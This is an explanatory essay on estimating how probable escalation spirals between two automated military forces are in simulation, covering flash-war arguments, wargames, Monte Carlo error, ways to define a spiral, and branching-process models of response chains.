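# Estimating the probability of escalation spirals between two automated forces in simulation

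## What is being estimated, and why ordinary simulation misses it

An escalation spiral is a chain of responses between two armed forces, in which each use of force by one side provokes more from the other until the exchange passes a stated limit. If software on both sides decides when to fire, the chain could finish before a commander understood that it had begun. Most encounters between two such forces would probably end after a shot or two, and the aim is to estimate the probability that one becomes a spiral. There is no data from a war between two fully automated forces, so the estimate has to come from simulation, but spirals may be so rare that thousands of simulated encounters never produce one.

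An engagement simulation is a computer model of a fight between armed units. The program tracks each unit's position and remaining ammunition, and updates the situation in small time steps. At each step it computes what the sensors detect, applies each unit's rule for deciding whether to shoot, and draws random numbers for chance events, such as whether a missile hits or a radar mistakes a bird for a drone. An engagement is one use of force by one side against the other. The trigger is the first engagement, or the false alarm, that may lead to responses. A run is one complete simulated encounter, from trigger to end. Because the random draws differ, two runs from the same starting position can end quite differently.

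Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, used a tabletop game related to such a model. They changed the rules and engagement statistics of a commercial wargame to allow for remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They were interested in how well the vehicles would fight, not in whether the fighting would escalate.

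### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s. Once a crew switches on the automatic mode, the system detects and shoots by itself, because incoming missiles leave no time for a person to decide. Offensive weapons have since been automated too. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by Russian drones that were beyond their operators' control. Their software steered them towards fuel canisters near a petrol station, and one exploded beside three civilians running for shelter, killing them.

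In these cases only one side was automated. When both sides are, each reacts to the other's actions. One side's sensors register a launch and its software returns fire, the other side's sensors register that fire, and so on. If each response takes two seconds and a commander needs five minutes to understand what is happening, the two forces can make 150 successive responses in that time. The fear is that such an exchange will escalate too fast for people to control, which Scharre calls a "flash war."

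Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) describes several routes to escalation, and speed is only part of the problem. A state that expects a sudden attack at machine speed has a reason to strike first. Leaders lose the time they need to exchange signals and look for a way out. And if one side eases off to show restraint, weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity may respond to the lull by attacking.

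An escalation spiral can occur without a malfunction in either force. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental escalation, where a state commits an escalatory act it did not intend (through a malfunction, say), from inadvertent escalation, where it acts on purpose without knowing that the act crosses the adversary's red line. A spiral could easily contain both. A malfunction could trigger it, and every later response could come from software working as its designers intended.

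Some analysts think the danger is overstated. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that better information may calm a crisis, and that an algorithm trained on the historical record would tend not to predict a war because wars are rare in it. It also considers it unlikely that any senior leader would hand all decisions to a machine. That is a fair point about presidents and cabinets, but it applies less to a ship's missile defences, which were handed over to machines decades ago.

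### The flash crash

The term comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent of its value within minutes and recovered in less than an hour (Keating 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*). According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, two US regulators traced the fall to an algorithm that a mutual fund was using to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) as a hedge. Between 2.41 and 2.44 pm the selling drove those futures down about 3 percent. High-frequency traders' programs then began buying the same contracts and reselling them to one another, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

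Sources disagree about how much the trading programs were to blame. Brown, Gould and Hamilton, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, call high-frequency algorithms the primary drivers, whereas the regulators' account starts with the mutual fund's order. Euromoney reported that some people in the trade doubted the regulators' account too. The dispute doesn't undermine the regulators' more modest lesson, quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, that interacting automated programs can quickly drain a market of liquidity, so the mechanism is real at least in share trading.

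The comparison does not hold for how the episode ends. After the crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual stocks, under which exchanges halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price swings by 10 percent within five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Brown, Gould and Hamilton point out that this works because an exchange has authority over the traders and can stop all of them at once. Nobody has that authority over two armies. The comparison also doesn't help estimate frequency, because one can count crashes against trading days, but there is no such record of encounters between automated forces.

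### The RAND wargame

RAND had people play out such a conflict. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four countries had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, gave the question behind it in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020): "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?"

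Fukuda's account for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation (2020) describes the game move by move. China's decision-support AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first loss of life in the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew.

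RAND's report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda's account suggests that the escalation was slower than this implies. It took several moves, and at least one decisive step, the sinking of the submarine, came after the allies decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. Misreading and the perception that shooting at unmanned craft would have few consequences seem to have mattered as much as speed.

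The game provides very little evidence about how often escalation occurs, because it is only one trial. An event with a true frequency of 5 percent turns up in one trial out of twenty on average, so one escalation in one game is compatible with almost any frequency. RAND also chose a tense scenario rather than drawing one at random, and different players might have played it differently. RAND reasonably describes its report as exploratory.

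Other games have the same limitation or a worse one. Keating took part in one at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in which a Chinese naval AI system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, but the malfunction was scripted. The CSIS study randomly assigned 29 experienced players to two groups, one of which knew how far the rival state had integrated AI. The groups' initial crisis responses showed no statistically significant difference. With so few players, this result provides only a little evidence about how they behave, and the game can't be used to estimate the probability of escalation because the organisers had fixed the rival's moves in advance so that it escalated whatever the players did.

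### Naive Monte Carlo

A computer can play the encounter as often as the budget allows. The obvious procedure is to run the simulation many times without altering it and count how often the event happens. This is naive Monte Carlo. If k of n independent runs end in a spiral, the estimate of the probability p is

p̂ = k / n

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole exercise it averages out to p. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n. For rare events the useful measure of accuracy is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p itself:

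relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

If the true probability is one in a million, an error of one in a thousand is a thousand times larger than the quantity being estimated. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the formula for relative error is approximately 1/√(np). The product np is the expected number of spirals, so relative accuracy depends almost entirely on that number, not on the number of runs as such. A relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 spirals, and 5 percent requires about 400.

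In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) rearrange the formula to give the number of runs needed for a chosen relative error δ, n = 1/(pδ²). If p is one in a million and δ is 0.1, n is 100 million, which would take a little over three years at one second per run.

| True probability per run | Runs for 10 percent relative error | Time at one second a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,000 | under 3 hours |
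| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | 12 days |
| 1 in 1 million | about 100 million | 3.2 years |
| 1 in 100 million | about 10 billion | 317 years |

Runs are independent, so they can be split across many computers. At one second per run, a thousand processors would finish the 100 million runs in about 28 hours. But that gives one estimate for one version of the two control programs, and any change to either program or to the assumptions about the adversary requires a new set of runs. A detailed simulation may also take far more than a second per run.

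Beck and Zuev stress that the accuracy of naive Monte Carlo does not depend on the number of random quantities in the model or the shape of the set of dangerous combinations. The analyst also needs no theory of how spirals come about. The faster methods all give up some of these advantages.

### When no spiral appears

Suppose an analyst can run a simulation 10,000 times and the true probability of a spiral is one in a million per run. The chance of seeing even one spiral is about 1 percent. So about 99 times in 100 the estimate is zero, and otherwise it is at least one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but no single estimate is close to the true value.

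Even if no run produces a spiral, the number of runs puts an upper limit on the probability of one. If the true probability is p, the chance that n runs all pass without a spiral is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Statisticians call this 95 percent upper limit the rule of three. If p were higher than 3/n, n runs would all pass without a spiral less than one time in twenty. Beck and Zuev's Bayesian version, which starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, gives practically the same limit.

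For the analyst with 10,000 empty runs, the limit is 3 in 10,000. That limit is valid, but it is 300 times the true value, and it would be the same if the true value were one in a trillion. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million empty runs, or 35 days at one second each, compared with 100 million runs for a proper estimate. But if the true probability is one in a million, 3 million runs will contain at least one spiral 95 percent of the time, and the rule applies only when there are none. It can therefore be relied on only to give a limit well above the true probability.

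### Searching and estimating

Finding a spiral is much easier than estimating how probable one is. A tester can check whether two control programs can provoke each other into a runaway exchange by rigging the simulation, for example by placing the forces too close together, feeding both sides false alarms, or letting an optimiser adjust the timing until a spiral occurs. One success proves that the model permits a spiral, and engineers can use the record of that run to see what to fix.

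Searching for a spiral with an optimiser does not yield a probability. If the optimiser finds one on its 500th attempt, 1 in 500 is a meaningless estimate, because the optimiser chose the sensor errors instead of leaving them to chance. That combination of errors might occur once in ten thousand ordinary runs or once in ten trillion. A failed search does not give an upper limit on the probability either. The rule of three would give a limit of 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 runs without a spiral, but it assumes runs drawn from the unaltered model. Estimation methods can also push runs towards spirals, but only if they record exactly how far each push departs from the model's own probabilities.

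Wargames fall on the searching side of this distinction. Wong cites the RAND strategist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that have not occurred to them, and says that games are good for finding such things.

Engineers have applied the more efficient estimation methods to air traffic, power grids and road vehicles. There seems to be no published estimate for two automated forces, though armed forces may have unreleased ones. CSIS complains that claims about flash wars rest on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that nobody has tested them. The closest work addresses different questions. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, by Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, sets out the scenarios for a 2024 pilot study of whether forecasting can help assess the danger of nuclear escalation, and the crisis games that researchers have run with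 language models mostly concern national leaders' choices. Brown, Gould and Hamilton would like the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to build models that simulate escalation. They add that a battlefield circuit breaker would first need a measure of escalation based on countable quantities, such as the growth in the number of combatants. Estimating the probability of escalation also requires such a measure.

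## Defining an escalation spiral so that a program can detect it

To count escalation spirals, a simulation needs a rule for deciding whether a run contained one. Strategists have defined escalation many times, but rarely in a form a program could use. In *Dangerous Thresholds*, Morgan, Mueller and colleagues (2008) define it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. They add that these thresholds exist only in the participants' minds. In 1995, for example, NATO planners fired Tomahawk cruise missiles at an air-defence target in Bosnia because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation. Governments often don't know how they would react to an attack until it happens. A program can't look up what participants consider significant, so the analyst has to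 replace the threshold with something the simulation records.

The estimated probability of an escalation spiral depends on how the analyst defines one. In *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, Wilmes and van Waas (2024) simulated two nations that build autonomous weapons in response to each other. They counted a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rose by more than 50 percent in five years, and about 40 percent of 5,000 runs qualified. A cutoff of 20 or 100 percent would probably have given a very different figure from the same runs. None of these figures is the true frequency of arms races in the model, because an arms race is undefined there until someone picks a cutoff.

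A rule for detecting spirals can flag a battle that one side planned and would have fought anyway (a false positive), or miss a real spiral, for example because it developed slowly (a false negative).

### Counting engagements within a time limit

The simplest rule is a count, such as 50 engagements within ten minutes. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) applied a rule of this type to real share prices. It searched for moments when a price ticked at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all in under 1.5 seconds. It found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, and attributed them to machines reacting to each other too fast for people to take part.

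Later work casts doubt on that explanation. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied nearly the same rule to 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. In many of them, a single jump in the quoted price accounted for most of the move. A large order causes such a jump when few others are on offer, even if no program reacts to another. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the events look more like brief shortages of liquidity than chains of reactions, though they don't rule out other mechanisms. If they are right, the rule detects sudden price moves well, but many of the events it finds are not runaway reactions.

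A count of engagements has the same weakness. If one side launches a planned attack with 60 drones and the other side's air defence shoots at each of them, the count passes 50 within minutes, even though no spiral has occurred.

The time limit causes false negatives because some spirals are slow. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price their copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. Michael Eisen, who discovered the prices, explains in the AI Incident Database that one program set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the competitor's, and the other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first. Each round multiplied the price by 1.268. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) gives the peak as $23,698,655.93, on 18 April, when one of the sellers noticed. This was a true spiral between two automated systems, and it ran at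 two moves a day. Escalation in war can also be slow. Morgan and colleagues describe how the American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping grew from near insignificance to the ruin of Japan's economy without any single action that changed the terms of the conflict.

The exact length of the time limit may not matter much. When Henrichs and colleagues raised their limit from 1.5 to 2 seconds, the number of events rose by only 11 percent in 2014 and 7 percent in 2021. An analyst can make the same check on a simulation by recording the time of every engagement and applying several limits to the same runs.

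Counting engagements also doesn't measure how serious each one is. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military publication, describes an exchange that began on 10 February 2018, when Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria. Israel then struck the drone's base, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russia eventually intervened to calm the situation. A rule that requires 50 engagements could miss this exchange, even though each step was more serious than the last.

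### Rungs on an escalation ladder

An escalation ladder measures the seriousness of actions directly. The American strategist Herman Kahn arranged the possible steps between a disagreement and all-out nuclear war as 44 rungs in seven groups. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes that Kahn meant the ladder as an aid to thinking about crises and warned against treating it as a rigid template.

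*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation that represents escalation as numbers a program can read. Language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers and choose each turn from 30 options. Each option has a number that the models can't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. The use of nuclear weapons starts at 450, so a program can detect it by checking whether the run reached that number. Other simulations combine the severity of many actions into one score, as in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

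Escalation ladders describe leaders' decisions better than they describe exchanges between automated forces. According to the publisher's summary of Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965), leaders face a decision at every rung before the climb continues, whereas two automated forces can exchange fire hundreds of times without anyone deciding to climb. Ladders also distinguish too few levels of conventional fighting. Morgan and colleagues point out that more than half of Kahn's rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons and few are purely conventional. On Payne's version, artillery exchanges and limited air strikes are at 60. Two forces could trade 500 missiles and still be at 60, so the ladder would miss the kind of spiral that automation makes most likely.

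A ladder also produces false positives, because one side can escalate alone and the ladder registers the step whether or not anything provoked it. For example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break a stalemate, and hoped that nobody would respond in kind.

The Forge's essay draws on the political scientist Richard Smoke, who saw escalation as the crossing of limits that are objective and that both sides recognise. If Smoke is right, a program could hold a shorter list of these limits, such as the first attack on a crewed aircraft or the first strike on a city, and record which ones each run crosses. The Tomahawk case suggests that no such list would be complete. It would still be a useful second measure alongside a count, because a count alone would not distinguish a chain of 50 shots at unmanned drones from a chain of 50 that includes a shot at a crewed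 warship.

### Growth

The word "spiral" suggests growth, so another candidate rule uses the response ratio, m, which is the average number of engagements that one engagement provokes from the other side. The rule counts an exchange as a spiral if m is above 1, because the exchange then tends to grow.

It is hard to estimate m from a single run because m is an average and the run provides only a few samples. Suppose the number of responses to each engagement follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events, with a mean of 0.5. About 9 percent of engagements then provoke two or more responses, even though exchanges between these forces nearly always die out quickly. A rule that looks for growth over a minute or two would flag many of these short bursts. It would also flag a planned attack that arrives in waves of increasing size. It would miss two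 forces that answer each other one for one until they run out of ammunition, because the rate of fire never grows.

Growth is better understood as a property of a pair of forces than as an event in a run. Whether m is above or below 1 matters a great deal, but the record of one encounter is not the place to look for it.

### Too late to intervene

A spiral could be defined as an exchange that has passed the point where people can intervene in time, which is the fear behind flash wars. Johnson and colleagues give some minimum times for human responses. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that a king is in checkmate, and in many activities the quickest anyone can notice a signal and physically react is about a second. A commander directing many units needs far longer.

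On its own, this rule flags too much. A ship's defences may fire at four incoming missiles and finish in 15 seconds, before any officer could have stopped them, but the system is designed to do this. The rule also misses slow spirals like that of the fly book, because a seller could have corrected the price on any day, even though nobody checked it.

The time a commander needs to intervene is more useful for choosing the limit in a count of responses. If the commander needs five minutes and a response occurs every two seconds, as in the earlier illustration, the limit would be about 150. The limit should also be well above the largest exchange that either side would plan for.

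### Responses from both sides

A count is much more reliable if it includes only engagements that belong to one chain. The simulation applies each unit's firing rule, so it can save the input that satisfied the rule. If an earlier engagement provoked the unit to fire, the program can record that engagement as the new one's parent. An engagement carried out under a unit's original orders has no parent and doesn't add to the chain. A planned attack by 60 drones then counts as 60 separate triggers, each with perhaps one response, instead of as one long chain.

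To count as a spiral, the chain should also include responses from both sides. Otherwise, a battery that answers one false alarm by firing 60 interceptors at once would exceed a limit of 50, even though the other side never reacted. Wilmes and van Waas made this distinction among the runs that met their rule for an arms race. Both nations sharply increased their spending in about 79 percent of those runs, and only one did in the rest. Even in the 79 percent, the two nations may have increased spending for separate reasons rather than in response to each other.

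Recording an event's parent, the earlier event that triggered it, is hard if the control program is a neural network that takes in the whole radar picture and outputs a decision to fire, because no single input is clearly the cause. The analyst can instead repeat the simulation from the same starting positions with one side's automatic response switched off. Suppose 40 runs in a million pass the limit when both sides respond automatically, and 35 in a million still pass it when only one side does. Most of the events the rule detects would then have happened anyway, and mutual reaction would account for only about 5 in a million. If the rate with one side switched off were close to zero instead, nearly all the detected events would depend on mutual reaction, as the rule intends.

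The comparison is only meaningful between large sets of runs. Two runs with the same random draws soon diverge once one side stops firing, because different units survive and the draws then apply to different events. Switching off a side's response also changes more than the chain, since a force that never shoots back gets destroyed, and the attacker may fire more shots at the easy targets. Replacing the automatic response with one that waits several minutes for a human decision is a fairer test, and arguably closer to what a government would ask. The analyst should run this test for each side in turn.

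Wilmes and van Waas's results show why the comparison has to change one thing at a time. Their model generally produced no arms races when the nations did not react to each other, but this result was limited to scenarios where the rising nation also couldn't build high-quality systems and needed many people to operate its systems. This is consistent with reaction driving the race, but it doesn't separate the effect of reaction from the effects of the other two conditions.

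### The event in mathematical form

An escalation spiral is a chain of at least N engagements, linked by responses from both sides, that occurs before the exchange ends or the run reaches its time limit.

Mathematicians call this a first-passage event: a changing system enters one set of states before it enters another. Let A be the calm set, the states in which the exchange is over. Let B be the set of states in which the chain has reached N engagements, and let T be the time limit. If τ_A and τ_B are the times at which the run first enters A and B, starting just after the trigger, the probability of a spiral is

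p = P(τ_B < τ_A and τ_B ≤ T)

*Compound Multivariate Hawkes Processes* (Karim, Laeven and Mandjes, 2023) estimates the probability of a similar first passage in insurance, in which claims that set off further claims exhaust an insurer's reserve.

Defining the event this way requires a definition of calm. Calm should mean that no weapon is in flight, no response is pending, and neither side has fired for longer than the slowest automatic response takes. If the program ends the run at the first pause in firing, it can cut off chains that would have continued, which makes the estimate too low. If either control program is designed to exploit a lull, the quiet period must also be long enough for that program to act.

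Runs that reach the time limit T without entering A or B count as non-spirals, but some of them may be slow spirals that hadn't finished. If one run in a thousand ends this way and the estimated probability is one in a million, the unfinished runs outnumber the detected spirals a thousand to one. If just one in a thousand of those unfinished runs were a slow spiral, the true probability would be about twice the estimate. The analyst should report the number of unfinished runs and extend T until it is small compared with the number of spirals.

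### Per trigger, per mission or per year

The definition above gives the probability of a spiral per trigger, because each run starts from one trigger. Triggers include false alarms, so the probability depends on which false alarms the analyst counts. If nine out of ten false alarms never lead either force to fire, counting them all makes the forces no safer, but it makes the probability per trigger ten times smaller than counting only those that lead to firing.

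Suppose the probability is one in a million per trigger and a mission, such as a week-long naval patrol, involves 20 triggers on average. The expected number of spirals is then 20 in a million per mission. A yearly figure also depends on the number of missions, which the engagement simulation can't supply. These conversions assume that the probability is the same for every trigger, but triggers may cluster when tension is high, and a few bad days can then account for much of a year's risk. Share prices show similar clustering. Of the 1,461 events that Henrichs and colleagues found in 2021, 492 fell on 28 January, during a surge of speculative trading, and 444 of those were in the shares of American Airlines.

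The 40 percent figure for arms races is easy to misread without a clear denominator. Wilmes and van Waas spread their 5,000 runs evenly across the ranges of uncertain inputs, such as how long each nation takes to buy weapons, so the figure is a share of the input combinations they tried, including some they considered unrealistic. It isn't the probability that two real nations will enter an arms race, which they say they weren't trying to predict.

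### The two-force example

A simple model is useful for checking estimation methods because its exact answer is known. In the two-force example, a trigger counts as the first engagement. Each engagement provokes a random number of responses from the other side, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean m, independently of everything else. A spiral is a chain of at least 50 engagements, including the first. The model does not track time, and ammunition is unlimited.

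In a short run, a unit on one side might fire by mistake and the other side might respond twice. The first response provokes nothing, and the second provokes one engagement, which provokes nothing further. The chain ends with a length of 4.

To simulate this, the program only needs to track the length of the chain so far and the number of engagements whose responses it has yet to draw. The run is in the calm set A when no responses are left to draw, and in set B when the chain's length reaches 50. This kind of model is called a branching process, and mathematicians originally used it to study how populations grow or die out.

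The length of the chain, S, follows the Borel distribution:

P(S = n) = e^(−mn) (mn)^(n−1) / n!

The formula comes from counting responses. A chain of n engagements contains n − 1 responses, since every engagement except the first is a response to another. The total number of responses that n engagements provoke has a Poisson distribution with mean mn, so it equals n − 1 with probability e^(−mn) (mn)^(n−1) / (n − 1)!. But this probability includes sequences in which the chain would have ended earlier, for example because the trigger provoked no response. On average, exactly one in n of the sequences continues the chain until the last engagement. Dividing by n turns (n − 1)! into n! and gives the formula.

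With m = 0.5, the chain stops at the trigger 61 percent of the time and has length 2 another 18 percent of the time. Adding up the probabilities for all lengths of 50 or more gives the probability of a spiral:

| Response ratio m | Average chain length | Probability of at least 50 engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.3 in 10 million |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 in 100,000 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 in 1,000 |
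| 0.8 | 5 | 1.0 percent |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 percent |
| 1.0 | infinite | 11 percent |
| 1.2 | infinite | 32 percent |

The probability of a spiral is extremely sensitive to m when m is small. Raising m from 0.5 to 0.6 makes a spiral almost 80 times as likely, but lengthens the average chain only from 2 engagements to 2.5. An analyst who watched a few hundred ordinary encounters would have trouble telling a pair of forces with m = 0.5 from a pair with m = 0.6. At m = 0.5, naive Monte Carlo would need about 137 million runs to estimate the probability with a relative error of 10 percent.

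The probability of escalation is just as sensitive to the limit. With m = 0.5, the probability of a chain of at least 20 engagements is about 8 in 10,000, and the probability of at least 100 is about 1.7 in 100 billion. A probability of escalation therefore means little unless the limit is reported with it.

### Stable and unstable pairs

If m is below 1, every chain eventually dies out, and the pair of forces is stable. If m is above 1, some chains never do. The probability q that a chain dies out is the smallest solution of

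q = e^(m(q−1))

because the chain ends only if every response to the trigger starts a chain that ends too. For m = 1.2 the solution is 0.686, so about 31 percent of triggers start an exchange that never stops. In reality it would stop when one side ran out of weapons or targets.

In a stable pair with m = 0.5, a chain reaches 50 only through a long run of bad luck, and 89 percent of the chains that get there end before they reach 60. In an unstable pair with m = 1.2, 97 percent of the chains that reach 50 go on forever. By the time a chain reaches a limit of 50, most of the damage has therefore usually been done if the pair is stable, but it has only begun if the pair is unstable.

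An unstable pair hardly needs special methods. About one run in three contains a spiral, so ten ordinary runs would probably reveal the problem, and the sensible response is to change the control programs. Estimating a tiny probability makes sense mainly for pairs that are stable in nearly all circumstances. Stable pairs are not necessarily safe, however. At m = 0.8 every chain dies out, but one trigger in a hundred still leads to 50 engagements or more.

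The response ratio of real forces won't be constant. It may rise when the forces are close together or when jamming confuses their sensors. Suppose that m is 0.5 for nearly all triggers, but 1.2 for one trigger in 100,000. The average of m barely changes, but the overall probability of a spiral rises to about 4 in a million, over five times the figure for a constant 0.5. More than 80 percent of the spirals come from the rare unstable encounters rather than from bad luck in ordinary ones, and a method that looks only for bad luck may never find the unstable ones.

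### Unequal forces

The two forces in the example respond equally strongly, but real forces would not. Let a be the average number of responses by force 1 to one engagement by force 2, and let b be the average number of responses by force 2 to one engagement by force 1. Over a full round, one engagement by force 1 leads to an average of a × b further engagements by force 1. The pair is stable if a × b is below 1.

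Neither side can therefore judge stability from its own program alone. Suppose force 1 responds twice to each engagement, which looks reckless, and force 2 responds only 0.4 times on average. The product is 0.8, so the pair is stable. If a software update raises force 2's average to 0.6, the product becomes 1.2 and the pair is unstable. Force 2 still responds less than once per engagement, and its designers might consider it restrained. The booksellers' programs had the same structure. One always priced slightly below the competitor, which would be harmless against most opponents, but the product of the two multipliers was 1.268.

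A force can also provoke itself, for example if one battery's launch puts the neighbouring batteries on alert and they fire too. A response matrix accounts for this. Its entry in row i and column j is the average number of engagements by force i that one engagement by force j provokes. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix is the factor by which the exchange grows, in the long run, from each generation of responses to the next, and the pair is stable if this factor is below 1. With no self-provocation it equals √(ab), which is below 1 exactly when ab is. If each engagement provokes an average of 0.75 engagements by the other force and 0.3 by the same force, the largest eigenvalue is 1.05, so the pair is unstable even though every entry is well below 1.

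The same condition applies to Hawkes processes, which add timing to the branching model. Each event raises the rate of further events, and a decay function describes how quickly this effect fades. Seismologists use these processes to model aftershocks. When there are several types of event, as with two forces, Karim and colleagues call the processes mutually exciting, and they assume a largest eigenvalue below 1 to guarantee that every cluster of events is finite. They note that cluster size follows the Borel distribution when there is only one type of event, but that no explicit formula is known for several types. The two-force example avoids this problem because its two sides behave identically, so the program can ignore which side fired. For unequal forces, the probability has to be computed numerically, and Karim and colleagues use importance sampling for the related problem of the insurer's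 reserve.

Stretching or compressing the decay function, while keeping the average number of responses the same, changes how fast a chain unfolds but not how many engagements it contains. Two pairs of forces could have the same response matrix and the same probability of reaching 50 engagements, yet one pair could get there in two minutes and the other in two weeks. A commander could probably interrupt the slower chain if someone was monitoring it.

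## Preparing the simulation and choosing a method

The two-force example has one source of chance, the number of responses to each engagement, and a program can store its state as two numbers. A detailed engagement simulation may draw random numbers in hundreds of places and track thousands of quantities. Before estimating anything, the analyst has to know the probabilities used in those draws and be able to repeat any run exactly. Some methods also require stopping a run partway through and restarting it from that point.

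### Sources of chance

Every source of chance needs a stated probability distribution. The main sources are starting positions, sensor errors, message delays, equipment faults, and any random choices in either force's policy, which is the rule its control program uses to pick an action. These distributions can come from expert knowledge or from data (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). If an analyst knows only the range of a variable, such as a message delay of 0.1 to 3 seconds, the simulation can show that a spiral is possible but not how probable it is.

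Data are usually scarcest for the events that matter most. A spiral may require a delay so long that only one message in 100,000 experiences it, and a log of 1,000 messages provides almost no information about such delays. The analyst has to assume how quickly the probability falls off for long delays, and should repeat the estimate with other assumptions.

It also matters whether errors occur together. Suppose a force has four radars, each of which gives a false alarm in 1 percent of scans. If the errors are independent, all four give a false alarm in the same scan once in 100 million scans. But if a jammer fools all four in one scan in 10,000, these joint false alarms are at least 10,000 times as frequent. A simulation that draws each radar's errors independently would underestimate that frequency, even if each radar's error rate were exactly right.

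The adversary's policy is the hardest part to specify because the analyst rarely has a copy of it, so the simulation uses a stand-in called the opponent model. The adversary's real programming is unknown to the analyst but doesn't vary from run to run, so it is better to give a separate estimate for each plausible opponent model than to average over them. An average of one in a million could come from ten equally plausible models, nine of which never produce a spiral while the tenth produces one in every 100,000 runs.

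### Deterministic policies

A policy is deterministic if the same input always leads to the same action. Many firing rules are like this, for example "fire if the target is hostile, in range and approaching". A neural network is deterministic too if it always takes the action it rates highest, though developers often train such networks with some randomness in their choices. The analyst should simulate the version that the force would actually use. (Language models that choose their words at random need separate treatment.)

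If both policies are deterministic, all the probability lies in the starting conditions and the noise. Corso and colleagues write this as

s = f(x)

where x is the list of all random inputs to a run, s is the run that results, and f is the simulator with both control programs inside it. The probability of a spiral is then the probability that x falls in the set D of inputs that lead to one:

p = P(x ∈ D)

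The Poisson draws in the two-force example are compatible with this, because the number of responses could vary with sensor errors and the positions of the units even if the software doesn't pick it at random.

If the simulation has no randomness after the start, 10,000 runs from the same starting position all give the same result. If none produces a spiral, applying the rule of three would wrongly give an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, because the analyst has in effect made only one run. To get a probability, the analyst has to vary the starting position. Suppose the forces start between 10 and 110 kilometres apart, with every distance equally likely, and a spiral occurs only within one band of distances a metre wide. The probability is then 1 in 100,000. Multilevel splitting, which copies runs partway through, can't help because every copy would repeat the original. Importance sampling can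 help if the analyst knows roughly where the band is, by drawing more starting distances from around it.

### Saving and restarting a run

Splitting requires a simulator that can pause a run and resume it from the saved state, with each resumed copy using new random numbers. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, call these two requirements restartability and independent continuation.

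The saved state must include everything that can affect what happens next. This includes not only positions and ammunition but also missiles in flight, messages in transit, each side's current radar picture and any memory inside a learned policy. A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers from one time step to the next, and these are its only record of earlier inputs. If the program resets them when it restarts a run, the force has no record of a shot fired at it two seconds earlier and may not respond. The estimated probability would then apply to forces that lose their memory whenever the analyst copies a run.

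The program that detects spirals also depends on past events, so the saved state needs to include the length of each chain, the parent of each engagement and the time since the last shot. López and Azarbahram had a similar problem when they simulated a wireless network that failed if its delay stayed above a threshold for five seconds. The delay at a given moment doesn't show how long it has been above the threshold, so they added a counter to the saved state.

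*Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) explains that earlier methods of constructing a score automatically are ineffective when an event is rare because it depends on unlikely timing. For example, two forces might spiral only when a ceasefire message arrives after an automatic response has started. The program then needs to save the time remaining until the message arrives and until the response starts, and the score has to take both times into account.

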